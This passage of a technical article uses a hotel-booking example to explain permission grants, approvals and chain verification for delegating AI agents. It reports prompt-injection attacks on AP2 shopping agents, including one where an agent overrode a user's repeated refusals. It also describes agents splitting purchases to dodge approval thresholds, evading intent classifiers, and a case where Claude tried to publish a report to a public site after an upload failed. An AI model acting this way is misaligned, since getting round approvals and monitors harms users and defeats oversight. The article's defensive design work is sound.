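Ana had to list `kind` in her grant because the platform refuses unlisted arguments once any argument is constrained, a rule Niyikiza calls closed-world mode. Suppose the hotel platform adds an `extras` argument to its booking tool after Ana has signed her grant. The platform refuses any request that uses `extras` because her grant does not list it. Without the rule, the booking agent could order a 360-euro room and add a 700-euro spa package that the price limit did not cover. Macaroons and Biscuit leave an argument unrestricted if no constraint mentions it, unless the service adds a rule of its own.

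The rule also requires every listed argument to be present, so the booking agent can't avoid the price limit by leaving out the price. This is why a child has to list exactly the same arguments as its parent. If it added one, it would allow only requests that the parent refuses, and if it dropped one, every request it allowed would lack an argument the parent requires.

There are two practical difficulties:

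- **Optional arguments do not fit.** The request must include a promotional code if the grant lists one, and must not include one if the grant constrains other arguments but omits the code. The simplest solution is for the tool to accept an empty code, which the grant can then allow as one of the values.
- **An empty list of constraints allows everything.** If Ana's grant contained `"book": {}`, the planner could book anything at any price. A programmer who deletes the constraints one by one during testing makes the grant stricter until deleting the last one, which removes every limit. Software that issues grants should ask for confirmation before it signs an empty list.

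### Typed constraints, Datalog and Cedar

The typed constraints in the June version of Niyikiza's draft cover exact values, numerical ranges, lists of allowed or excluded values, and the contents of lists. A grant can combine several constraints on one argument, or allow any value. But each constraint applies to a single argument, so the planner would have to issue two grants to set a limit of 400 euros in Lisbon and 300 in Porto.

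In Datalog, a Biscuit can express both limits in one check:

```
check if city("Lisbon"), price($p), $p <= 400
      or city("Porto"),  price($p), $p <= 300;
```

Datalog derives new facts from existing ones by applying rules, so it also suits conditions such as "any hotel that belongs to an approved chain". However, no program can decide for every pair of recursive Datalog rule sets whether one allows less than the other. Biscuit avoids this problem by evaluating the whole chain of approvals.

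Cedar policies can relate the requester, the action, the resource and the surrounding facts. The language has no loops, so evaluation always finishes, and analysis tools can compare many policies automatically. Niyikiza mentions Cedar as a possible basis for a richer constraint type, but warns that the new type would need a reliable way to compare parent and child, as well as to decide single requests.

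| Language | What it can express | Comparing two grants | Cost of a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed constraints | Limits on one argument at a time | Fixed rules for each pair of types | Small and predictable |
| Biscuit's Datalog | Relations between arguments, and rules that derive facts | Impossible in general | Usually small, but needs a cap on time and derived facts |
| Cedar | Relations between the requester, action, resource and context | Possible with analysis tools, but no standard procedure for grants | Small for ordinary policies; comparison can take much longer |

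Prakash measured Datalog checks of under a millisecond for Biscuit chains five levels deep. An attacker could write a rule that takes far more computation, so Biscuit libraries stop evaluation when it exceeds set limits. Comparing Cedar policies during a request can also take too long. If one verifier runs out of time and another does not, they may disagree about the same chain. It is therefore better to run Cedar's analysis when somebody writes a policy, and to evaluate the whole chain when a request arrives.

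Typed constraints suit most purchases, file access and messages because people can easily read and test them. But the rules for comparing them need more scrutiny. Niyikiza reports that an automated search found no errors among cases with up to eight constraints and eight values, and that wider verification is still in progress. A builder should test every combination of parent and child types, including those the software should reject.

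### Who supplies the facts

A signature protects the text of a constraint, but it does not ensure that the facts a verifier checks the constraint against are true. Some of those facts come from the verifier's own records, and others come from the agent making the request.

| Fact | Usual source | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | The agent's signed request | The tool does something other than what the arguments describe |
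| Time | The verifier's clock | The clock is wrong, or the grant doesn't specify a time zone |
| Price | The platform's own records | The platform charges a different price from the one it checked |
| Counterparty | The platform's register of hotels | A fraudulent hotel has registered under a familiar name |
| Location or network | The address of the incoming connection | Another machine relays the request |
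| Task or purpose | The agent's own statement | The agent is mistaken, misled or lying |

The price limit works well in the Lisbon case because the platform has the room's actual price. The limit would not work if the platform accepted the agent's figure of 360 euros and then charged the current rate of 520.

Zagidulin and Caballero give "only usable during work hours" and "only from this network" as examples of policies that a permission should be able to express. The platform can check working hours with its own clock if the grant specifies the time zone and holidays. A network rule is weaker because it checks the address of the machine that connects directly to the platform, and an attacker can relay requests through a machine inside the approved network.

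Purpose is the least reliable of these facts, because an agent can write anything in a purpose field like the one AIP requires. If a constraint accepted only "sales trip", an agent could enter that even if Ana was not travelling to make a sale.

A builder can often replace a purpose with facts that the verifier can check. Ana's grant specifies a city, dates and a maximum price instead of "for the Lisbon sales trip". If no checkable facts can replace the purpose, someone who knows it and does not control the agent should sign a statement about it. To enforce a limit on total spending, the verifier needs a shared record, because several agents may spend from the same budget at once.

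### When organisations use the same words differently

The hotel platform's `book` tool might reserve a room that Ana can cancel for free, while another company's `book` tool might charge her card immediately with no refund. A verifier that compares the two names finds a match but cannot detect this difference.

Niyikiza's draft compares tool names character by character and recommends web-style identifiers when several organisations are involved. The Lisbon grants shown earlier use the short names `search` and `book` for readability, but a real grant should use a full name under the hotel platform's domain so that another company's `book` tool doesn't match by accident.

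Even a full name can change meaning, because the platform can change what the tool does. The March version of the draft advised including a version number in the name, as in Niyikiza's example `https://billing-agent.example.com/tools/charge/v2`, or a hash of the tool's description. The June version omits this advice, but it is still worth following. With a hash, any change to the description produces a new name, so old grants stop working until someone reviews the change. But the hash covers only the description, so the operator could still change the program behind it.

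Argument values need definitions too. "Lisbon" could mean the Portuguese capital or a town in Maine, and a place code would specify which. A room at 395 euros may exceed a 400-euro limit once the hotel adds tourist tax. If the tool took the currency as a separate argument, a limit of 400 would be ambiguous unless the grant also fixed the currency.

Even a simple file-path rule can permit too much. An example in the March draft accepted any cleaned-up path that began with the permitted folder's path, so permission for `/data` would also have covered `/database`. The June version requires the path to be the folder itself or something inside it.

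No general vocabulary settles such questions for every service. Niyikiza proposes a public registry of constraint types, each with exact rules for testing and comparison. A verifier must refuse any type it does not recognise, because ignoring one would remove a limit. A specialised type therefore makes a grant more precise, but fewer services can accept it. For now, delegators should use the definitions that the resource's owner publishes. If the planner's company uses different terms, it should translate them before signing, because the hotel platform cannot check a translation made inside another company.

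### Checking a subtask against the original intent

Some limits cannot be defined exactly. Ana might write "book somewhere suitable for meeting clients". A verifier cannot compare that with "book a quiet hotel near the river" by checking numbers or lists. A language model could judge whether one fits the other, but two models may disagree, and the same model may change its answer if the wording changes.

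Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, describes a system designed for US government agencies that tests whether each subtask fits the original request. An agent that wants to delegate sends a description of the subtask to a central program called the Delegation Authority Service. The program checks the description in three steps:

1. A keyword filter looks for words such as "exfiltrate", which suggest an attack.
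2. A small language classifier judges whether the subtask contradicts the user's original goal.
3. If the classifier finds a contradiction, the program cancels the alarm when the description contains an ordinary working word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious keyword.

If the subtask passes and the requested permissions fit within the parent's, the service signs a new token. It also checks each later call against a list of permitted operations and each result against a list of permitted output types.

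The standard classifier detected only 1.7 per cent of malicious subtasks. After training on 190 examples of government delegation, it detected 88.3 per cent, but it also flagged 12.3 per cent of harmless subtasks before the third step. If 10 of 10,000 subtasks were malicious, a classifier with those rates would catch about 9 of them and raise about 1,230 false alarms.

The third step is meant to remove the false alarms, and Patil reports none for the complete system. But the same step can also cancel a correct alarm, and an attacker can easily put the word "verify" in a description. In a separate test, the intent check caught only 13 per cent of carefully reworded attacks.

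Some descriptions do not contain enough information for any classifier to judge them. One of Patil's examples is "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could describe community support or the sale of personal data to insurers. Patil wrote eight such descriptions. The keyword filter flagged none of them, and the trained classifier rated six as neutral.

The full system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's main benchmark and none of its 366 harmless cases. However, the checks on operations and outputs achieved the same result without the intent check, whose only effect was to stop some attacks earlier. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and built the attack categories so that at least one check could catch each of them. The paper also lists 88.3 per cent as the trained classifier's result on the 150 attacks, but no whole number out of 150 gives that percentage,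 so the figure probably comes from the earlier training test.

SentinelAgent also depends on a central authorisation service, because agents cannot sign their own delegations. Patil acknowledges that anyone who compromises the service defeats every guarantee. In a simulation with three copies of the service, two of which had to sign each token, the system survived the failure or corruption of one copy. This reduces the risk from a single machine, but agents still have to reach the service at every hop. That dependence matters more than the delay, since the check takes about 20 milliseconds.

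A builder could use an intent check to prompt a person to look more closely. It should not replace exact limits, which keep working when the classifier makes a mistake.

### Whether to forbid further delegation

Ana may trust the planner but not the companies the planner might hire. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp (2026) argues that trying to solve this by forbidding further delegation or capping the length of the chain often makes a system less secure.

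Karp describes someone who may query and update a database but may not delegate those permissions any further. This person wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. The safe choice would be to let the program only run queries, but the limit on delegation forbids this. They might therefore give the program their own credential, which also lets it update the database in their name. Even if they couldn't share the credential, they could pass the program's requests along as their own. In both cases the record leaves out the program's involvement.

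A cap also requires Ana to know how other companies organise their work. Her grant allows two steps after the planner's. If the booking company inserted a fraud-checking agent between its booking and payment agents, the payment agent would be the third step, and the platform would refuse every payment, even those within the spending limit.

Karp would replace the ban with a request such as "please do not delegate". A party that has to break the rule could do so and record why, and the delegator could use these records to improve the rule. Zagidulin and Caballero include this kind of request among the policies a permission format should support. But Karp contributed to their evaluation, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

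There is still a case for depth limits. Each additional grant takes time to check, so a verifier needs a maximum length beyond which it rejects a chain, in case an attacker sends an enormous one. Niyikiza adds that every intermediate agent makes choices that later agents inherit. A compromised planner could restrict the booking agent to one overpriced hotel run by an accomplice. That grant would pass every comparison because it would be narrower than Ana's. Fewer intermediaries would mean fewer opportunities for such an attack.

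However, the cap does not limit relayed requests. Niyikiza's March draft told issuers to choose the lowest depth that a task needed, but the June draft recommended leaving a margin, which is closer to Karp's position.

Neither side offers measurements. Karp relies on years of consulting and on the observation that most people follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs. An agent acting on an attacker's instructions might not behave this way and could ignore a request. But such an agent could also evade a ban by relaying, so the ban would provide little extra protection. It would also prevent honest agents from issuing narrower grants.

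The most sensible arrangement is for the verifier to set a generous maximum for its own protection and for the principal to make a request about who should receive the permission. Ana can protect herself better by keeping the grant small. If the planner can spend only 900 euros on one trip, an unexpected fourth agent can't spend more than that on a booking either.

### Signs of badly chosen limits

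Poor limits usually leave traces in the verifier's records before they cause serious harm:

- **Most grants contain wildcards or empty lists of constraints.** People may have copied a test grant, or the language may be unable to express the limit they want. The same problem occurs outside grants. Patil warns that an entry such as `GET /api/records/*` in a list of permitted operations may open far more records than a task needs.
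- **Refusals are frequent, and a broader grant soon follows.** Someone is probably widening permissions until the errors stop. The refusal message should identify the constraint that failed, so that the delegator can change only that one.
- **Child grants allow exactly what their parents do.** An agent may have a good reason for this, such as moving a task to a new key. If it happens at every hop, the agents are passing on everything they receive.
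- **One key appears in many unrelated tasks.** Several agents may be sharing it because a depth limit prevents them from obtaining their own grants.
- **Every purpose field contains the same sentence.** The software is filling in a required field, and the text says nothing about the task.
- **Refusals rise suddenly after a tool changes.** Existing grants may not list a new argument. Somebody should review what the argument does before adding it to new grants, and should not allow every value merely to restore service.
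- **Actual use stays far below the limit.** If Ana's hotel bookings have never cost more than 450 euros, a 5,000-euro limit mainly benefits a thief.

A builder can choose a better limit by testing a narrower draft grant against the past month's legitimate requests. If the draft would block only a few, the builder can give those requests separate grants or require a person to approve them, and handle all other requests under the narrower grant.

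## Adding approvals from people and other agents

In the Lisbon case, a booking above 300 euros needs Ben's approval as well as valid grants. An approval only satisfies a condition on using a permission and, unlike a grant, doesn't pass the permission on. Ben may have no permission to use the hotel account himself, so his signature can't start or extend a chain.

The platform has to distinguish approvals from grants. If the booking agent presented Ben's approval without the two grants, the platform would refuse the request. It would also refuse a 500-euro room that Ben had approved, because the planner's grant has a limit of 400 euros. A manager who raises that limit to 500 euros to allow the room is issuing a new grant, not an approval, and needs a permission for at least 500 euros.

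The condition should be as near the root as possible, so Ana should write it into her own grant. If it appeared only in the grant the planner issues, the planner could use Ana's grant to book a 900-euro room itself without asking Ben. Every later grant has to keep the condition, since dropping a required approval widens the permission. Alternatively, the platform could attach the rule to the firm's account, where it would cover every chain.

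### Sequences, independent approvals and k of n

A firm may want several people to approve an expensive booking. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dev must all approve it, with Carla checking travel safety and Dev checking supplier contracts.

In a sequence, Carla approves the hotel first, and Ben then signs a statement that includes a hash of her approval. The platform can verify from the hash that Ben had her decision when he made his own. A sequence suits cases where one decision depends on another. But the delays add up, and Ben may assume that Carla has already caught any problem.

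If the approvals are independent, all three people receive the request at once and sign the same description of it without seeing one another's answers. This is usually faster and prevents approvers from copying one another, but one absent approver blocks the booking.

A k-of-n rule accepts approvals from any k people on a list of n. If two of three people must approve, the firm can still book while Dev is on holiday, and a dishonest Dev can't approve a booking alone. In general, the rule tolerates n − k absent approvers and k − 1 dishonest ones. The verifier must count people instead of signatures, or Ben could be counted twice by signing with his old key and his new one.

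### Third-party caveats in macaroons

Macaroons, which link constraints with a keyed hash, have a built-in condition for requiring outside approval, which Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat. The approver satisfies it by issuing a second macaroon, called a discharge. Suppose the planner holds a macaroon for the hotel account, and the macaroon's current tag is s. In the formula below, ‖ joins two texts.

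1. The planner generates a random key r. It encrypts r and the condition "Ben approves this booking" so that only Ben's approval service can read them. The result is c.
2. The planner also encrypts r with the tag s, which gives v. The hotel platform can recompute s, so it will be able to recover r from v.
3. The planner adds v and c to the macaroon and computes a new tag, s′ = HMAC(s, v ‖ c). It gives the booking agent s′ but keeps s.
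4. The booking agent sends c to Ben's service, which decrypts it and asks Ben. If he agrees, the service creates a discharge that starts with the tag HMAC(r, c). It adds constraints of its own, such as "price = 360" and an expiry time ten minutes away.
5. The booking agent replaces the discharge's final tag with a hash of that tag and s′, then sends both macaroons with its request.
6. The platform recomputes s from its own secret key, decrypts v to obtain r, and checks the discharge. It then tests the constraints in both macaroons.

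The platform needs no relationship with Ben's service and can't read the condition inside c, so the firm can keep its approval procedure private.

Step 5 protects the agent if it sends the request to a fraudulent site by mistake. Without the hash, that site could attach Ben's discharge to another macaroon containing the same caveat. The hash ties the discharge to one macaroon but not to one booking, so if Ben's service added no constraints in step 4, the agent could use the same pair of macaroons to book several rooms.

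A macaroon is valid only if every caveat is met, so this one would need Ben's approval even for an 80-euro room. In *How to implement disjuction caveats?*, Akram (2017) asked how to express an either-or condition. Robert Escriva replied that two discharges can share an identifier and key but contain different constraints. The planner has r, so it can prepare a discharge that works only for prices up to 300 euros. The booking agent uses it for those rooms and asks Ben for a discharge when the price is higher.

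The same method can express a rule that two of three people must approve. The planner prepares a discharge for each pair of approvers, and each of these requires further discharges from both people in the pair. There are only three pairs, but a rule of three out of seven would need 35 combinations, and at that point it is simpler to run a service that counts the approvals.

### Signing the exact action

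Ben can instead sign the details of the booking with his own private key. Ana's grant would name the matching public key, so that the platform knows whose signature to look for. Here is the text Ben might sign at 09:30 on the day of the grants:

```json
{
  "action": "book",
  "price_eur": 360,
  "hotel": "HOTEL_REGISTRATION_NUMBER",
  "check_in": "2027-03-03",
  "check_out": "2027-03-06",
  "chain": "HASH_OF_GRANT_2",
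  "exp": 1801474800,
  "nonce": "RANDOM_ONE_TIME_NUMBER"
}
```

The second grant contains a hash of the first, so the `chain` field covers both. The platform compares the other fields with the booking it is about to make.

Ben's software could sign a hash of this text instead of the text itself, but then both sides would have to format the text identically, because one extra space changes the hash. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a similar problem in tying a request for approval to an earlier refusal. The draft defines an exact format for the hash, but recommends comparing the fields one by one because that needs no agreed format.

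Unlike a discharge, a signature reveals Ben's public key to the platform. But it is better evidence that Ben approved, because only someone with his private key could have made it. The planner, Ben's service and the platform all know or can recover the key r, so any of them could have made the discharge. For payments, stronger evidence usually matters more than hiding the approver.

Each field closes a particular gap.

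| Field | Value in Ben's approval | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Book | The agent uses approval for a free provisional hold to make a purchase |
| Amount | 360 euros | The agent books a 400-euro room, the most its grant allows |
| Hotel | One registered hotel | The agent switches to an accomplice's hotel at the same price |
| Dates | 3 to 6 March | If the grants allow other dates, the agent books a different week |
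| Chain | Hash of the planner's grant | Someone uses the approval for another trip |
| Expiry | 09:40 UTC | If the grants last for months, the agent books after the meeting is cancelled |
| One-time number | A random value | The agent books the same room twice |

The last row works only if the platform remembers each number until the approval expires.

Payment companies already follow a version of this rule. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* notes that the strong customer authentication required for electronic payments must be linked to the details of the transaction. A code that confirms a payment of 360 euros to one hotel should not work for anything else.

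These fields stop the agent from changing the booking after Ben signs, but the hotel could still move Ana to a worse room because the approval doesn't describe the room. The hotel could sign a full description of its offer, and Ben's approval could include a hash of it. Ben also has to see the text he is signing. If the booking agent controls the screen, it can display one hotel while Ben's device signs for another.

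The agent can bypass Ben's approval, whatever fields it contains, by splitting a purchase into bookings too small to require it. For example, if the 360 euros pay for two rooms at 180 euros each, the agent can book them separately so that neither booking exceeds 300 euros. Ana's exact dates would at least prevent it from splitting one room into a one-night booking for 120 euros and a two-night booking for 240. A better rule requires Ben's approval for any booking that takes the trip's total above 300 euros, although the platform then has to keep a running total. Splitting tends to leave a trace, such as several bookings at the same hotel within minutes, or a cluster of prices just below the threshold.

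### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced by Google, uses signed statements called mandates to control what shopping agents buy. Its current specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one finished purchase.

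When the user is present, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The shopping agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent puts a hash of the signed checkout into both closed mandates.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not rely on a language model, shows the mandates to the user and obtains a signature.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
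5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor completes the payment.

The shared hash prevents anyone from attaching the payment to a different purchase. The merchant has signed the checkout, so it can't quietly change the offer after the user approves it.

A user who will be absent signs open mandates in advance, which contain limits and the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself, and each verifier checks them against the limits. An open mandate is therefore a grant, while a closed mandate signed by the user is an approval. The hotel platform could accept the agent's signature for rooms up to 300 euros and require a person's signature above that.

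AP2 would not cover the whole Lisbon booking, though. None of its five roles is for a second approver like Ben, and the specification leaves delegation from one agent to another out of scope. A builder could define a new type of constraint that requires Ben's signature, but every verifier would have to support it. AP2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles, in which case the checks assigned to those roles don't provide independent protection.

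AP2 protects less well against double spending than against substitution. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model, and treats every agent as a possible attacker. Yet the same page tells the agent not to sign several purchases under one open mandate, an instruction a hijacked agent would ignore, and says only that payment companies "may" reject the extra purchases. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) sets the better requirement that verifiers themselves reject reused closed mandates and enforce total limits on open ones.

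### Security tests of AP2

Replay was a problem in the first version of AP2. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes checks that stop someone from reusing a mandate or using it in another context. Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay. Most attacks published since then target the steps before anyone signs.

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on version 0.1 and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without the attack. In six of the attacked trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. Every mandate was still valid. A careful user could still have rejected the shoes before signing, and the test covered only one shopping task and one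 older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Poisoned Mandates*, a poster by Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera at the DEF CON 34 security conference, reports a more worrying result. They put malicious text into one product description and ran it through AP2's reference implementation. In one attack, the agent overrode a user who had refused seven times. In another, the text passed eight checkpoints meant for a human, including the one-time password. All five attacks produced validly signed payment mandates for purchases the user had never approved. A checkpoint doesn't protect the user if the agent can report the user's answer itself, so the user's decision must go directly to the component that signs.

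Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 of AP2 and catalogued 48 threats, eight of which they rated high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. Their five demonstrations covered all eight. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so the results show that the attacks can work but not how often they would succeed in practice. One of their requirements is that the trusted surface faithfully display what the user signs. AP2 makes this surface non-agentic, but builders still have to make sure it displays the right text.

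### AuthZEN's approval profile

Companies often handle approvals through a ticket or an internal website. McGuinness's profile would give software a standard way to start that process after a refusal. It extends AuthZEN, the standard format for querying a decision service. For Ana's booking, it would work like this:

1. The hotel platform asks its decision service about the 360-euro booking. The service answers "no", but adds that someone could approve the request and gives a deadline for asking.
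2. The platform sends the request to an approval service, along with evidence that ties it to that refusal.
3. The approval service returns a task number and contacts Ben. The platform checks the task from time to time or waits for a message.
4. After Ben approves, the platform asks the decision service again and includes a reference to his approval.
5. The decision service applies its current rules and can still refuse.

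The first "no" remains a refusal, and Ben's approval is only one of the facts considered in the second decision. If Ana's firm closed the account while Ben was at lunch, the platform refuses the booking despite his approval. The approval service must also check that Ben is allowed to approve the request, including under any rule against approving his own requests.

Using the profile for payments carries two risks. An approval always covers the requester, resource and action, but it covers other facts, known as the context, only if the decision service lists them. If the platform puts the price in the context but does not list it, Ben's approval of 360 euros would not be tied to that price. The draft also advises leaving one-time numbers out of the facts to be compared. Unless the platform tracks those numbers separately, the agent could use one approval for two identical bookings before the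 approval expires.

The profile also allows broad approvals, such as access to a whole class of resources for a fixed time. McGuinness argues that these could reduce interruptions by orders of magnitude. But an approval this broad has much the same effect as a grant, so the firm should limit it just as carefully.

A server still has to make the decision. The approval can be more portable because the approval service may sign it, but the signed approval is addressed to a particular decision service. Ben's signature on the exact action therefore fits a signed chain better, while the AuthZEN profile suits a firm that already sends its decisions through a central service.

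### How much extra approvers help

Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad requests. If three reviewers make independent mistakes and all must approve, a bad request passes only when all three miss it:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

If their mistakes coincide fully, the second and third reviewers add nothing and 10 per cent still pass. Most real groups lie somewhere in between. Let c be the share of requests on which all three behave as one reviewer, and assume that they are independent on the rest:

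Share missed = c × 10% + (1 − c) × 0.1%

When c is only 20 per cent, they miss about 2.1 per cent, which is roughly 20 times the figure for independent reviewers.

More reviewers also block more legitimate requests. The next table assumes that each reviewer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good ones.

| Rule | Bad requests that pass | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
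| All of three, independent | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three, independent | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All of three, mistakes fully coincide | 10% | 5% |

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers is a reasonable compromise for routine purchases because it improves on a single reviewer in both columns. Requiring all three makes more sense when a mistake would be very costly or irreversible.

A second reviewer may add little, as an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent). An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116, of which the testers caught only 6. Adding the testers' refusals would therefore have lowered the share of missed commands from 11.0 to 10.4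 per cent. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands overall, they would have caught about 16.

Three AI reviewers running the same model are likely to fall for the same trick, and even reviewers running different models can fail together if they all read the same poisoned hotel description. A builder can make their errors less alike by giving one reviewer the firm's travel policy and another the hotel's registration record, and by withholding the booking agent's explanation from at least one of them.

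Variety among approvers doesn't help if one operator controls them. Suppose the booking company runs three approving agents, each with its own key, and the platform requires approval from any two. The company can sign with two keys whenever it likes, so the platform is relying on the company alone. An attacker who breaks into the company can do the same. The verifier should therefore record which legal entity controls each approver's key and count each entity once. The company making the request shouldn't control any of the required approvals.

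### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. By August 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people with more at stake might do better. The decline over a session is still a strong reason to ask less often.

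Something similar may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who repeatedly review code written by AI agents. Among those who reviewed several agents' work, approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for three of the agents. The rate fell for a fourth agent, but that result comes from only ten reviewer-agent pairs. The similar rises suggest the reviewers became more lenient in general, although all three agents could have improved over the same period.

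The wording of prompts adds to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. Of these, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. For example, a prompt might show a command that runs a setup script but not what the script will do to the user's files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that people clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired or short of time. Software that learns from past approvals could count these clicks as trust and start approving more on its own. If Ben accepts 200 bookings in a row, the firm should check whether he is reading them before it raises his threshold.

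Bucci recommends scaling checks to the consequences of an action. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that lets routine actions proceed and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The limits in a chain can handle some of these checks more predictably than a classifier, because a limit of 300 euros stays the same whatever the agent writes.

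Users also seem to take larger questions more seriously. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that people were at least reading the plans. Ben might therefore do better with one request for the whole trip than with one for each room, transfer and meal, provided his approval lists every item and the total.

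Ben's screen should describe what will happen if he approves: "Pay Hotel X 360 euros for Ana, 3 to 6 March. Free cancellation until 1 March." *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether someone can undo an action, which helps an approver decide how carefully to check it. The firm can also test whether Ben is paying attention by occasionally sending him a harmless request with an obvious fault. If he approves it within two seconds, his other approvals probably provide little protection.

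### When an approver does not answer

If an approver doesn't respond, that should count as a refusal. Under McGuinness's profile, the platform denies access when it can't determine the status of an approval. Bucci accepts exceptions for emergencies and safety-critical systems, which would seldom include a hotel booking, but only if somebody has designed and justified the exceptions in advance.

The firm can plan for Ben's absence by naming a deputy in Ana's grant or by using a two-of-three rule. The booking agent could also look for a room below 300 euros, or place a free hold if its grant allows one. For real emergencies, the profile lets a request carry an emergency flag, which speeds up the process but does not grant access. McGuinness recommends keeping emergency access as brief as practical, notifying the resource's owner and reviewing how the access was used.

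The planner's grant lasts 30 minutes, so an answer from Ben after 45 minutes would arrive too late. The planner could sign a new grant, because Ana's lasts two hours, but Ben would have to sign again because his approval contains a hash of the old grant. If delays are common, his approval can instead name Ana's grant and the booking agent's key. It would then remain valid if the planner renewed its grant, and would still be tied to the same trip and agent. Under the AuthZEN profile, a later copy of the software can also pick up the task number, so no program has to keep running while Ben is in a meeting.

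An agent might not wait for an answer, however. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them permission. Anthropic describes a case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. When Ben doesn't answer, the booking agent might likewise split the trip into two smaller bookings or ask a more lenient approver. The platform should therefore link later requests for the same trip to the pending one, and show any new approver that Ben has already received that request.

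## Checking a chain when an agent makes a request

The booking agent now has two grants and Ben's approval, and it asks the hotel platform for the 360-euro room. The platform's verifier must check the grants, the approval and the request before the platform charges the firm's account. An attacker could have written any part of the message, so the verifier must also do these checks in a safe order.

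### The procedure in order

The steps below follow the algorithm in the March 2026 version of Niyikiza's draft, with the approval, revocation and replay checks that a purchase needs. The verifier refuses the request as soon as one step fails.

1. Limit the size and depth. The verifier measures the message before reading it. Niyikiza recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes for each grant and 256 for the chain, but a platform that expects two or three hand-overs can set far lower limits. It should also cap the number of grants.
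2. Find the root key. The verifier looks up who controls the account in the platform's own records. It never accepts a root key that arrives with the request.
3. Check each signature and parent link. Starting with the first grant, the verifier checks the signature and then compares the parent hash with the previous grant. It interprets a grant's contents only after the signature passes, so a stranger can't attack the software that parses them.
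4. Match each holder to the next signer. The key that signed a grant must be the one that the previous grant names as its holder. A verifier that took the key from the grant's own header would accept grants from anyone, because anyone can enclose a key and sign with it.
5. Check the times and the narrowing. Every grant must still be valid, must expire no later than its parent and must allow no more than its parent.
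6. Evaluate the constraints. The request must satisfy them according to the platform's own records of prices and hotels.
7. Check approvals and revocation. Any required approval must match this request, and nobody may have withdrawn a grant or key in the chain.
8. Confirm proof of possession. The holder of the last grant must have signed this exact request, including every argument.
9. Reject repeats. The verifier records the request's one-time number and refuses the request if that number is already on record.
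10. Act and log. The platform books exactly what it checked, then stores the request, the chain, the approval and the decision. It logs refusals too.

The verifier checks proof of possession after it has checked the chain, because an attacker can write a false grant that names the attacker's own key and then easily prove possession of that key.

In step 9, the verifier has to look up the number and record it in one indivisible operation. If the platform looked it up, booked the room and only then recorded it, two copies that arrived together would both pass. If the hotel's system fails after step 9, the agent can easily sign a new request, but Ben would have to sign again too, because his approval has its own one-time number. The platform can spare him this by storing the outcome beside each number and allowing a retry if no booking took place.

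### The 360-euro booking, step by step

The Lisbon grants shown earlier would fail this procedure. The `book` tool needs a `hotel` argument, but neither grant lists one, so the request would fail under the closed-world rule. Ana has to add `hotel` with a wildcard to her grant, and the planner has to copy it into the second grant. The platform keeps the rule about Ben's approval with the firm's account, because the token format has no standard field for it.

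At 09:32 the booking agent signs this proof:

```json
{
  "jti": "REQUEST_NUMBER",
  "iat": 1801474320,
  "aat_id": "grant-2",
  "aat_tool": "book",
  "hta": {
    "kind": "hotel",
    "hotel": "HOTEL_REGISTRATION_NUMBER",
    "city": "Lisbon",
    "check_in": "2027-03-03",
    "check_out": "2027-03-06",
    "price_eur": 360
  }
}
```

The `hta` field contains the tool's arguments. Before comparing these with the arguments it received, the verifier converts both to the same standard format, so differences in spacing or field order don't matter.

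| Step | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Size and depth | Two grants, a few kilobytes in total |
| 2. Root key | Ana's key controls the firm's account |
| 3. Signatures and links | Both signatures are valid, and the second grant contains the hash of the first |
| 4. Holders | The first grant names the planner's key, which signed the second |
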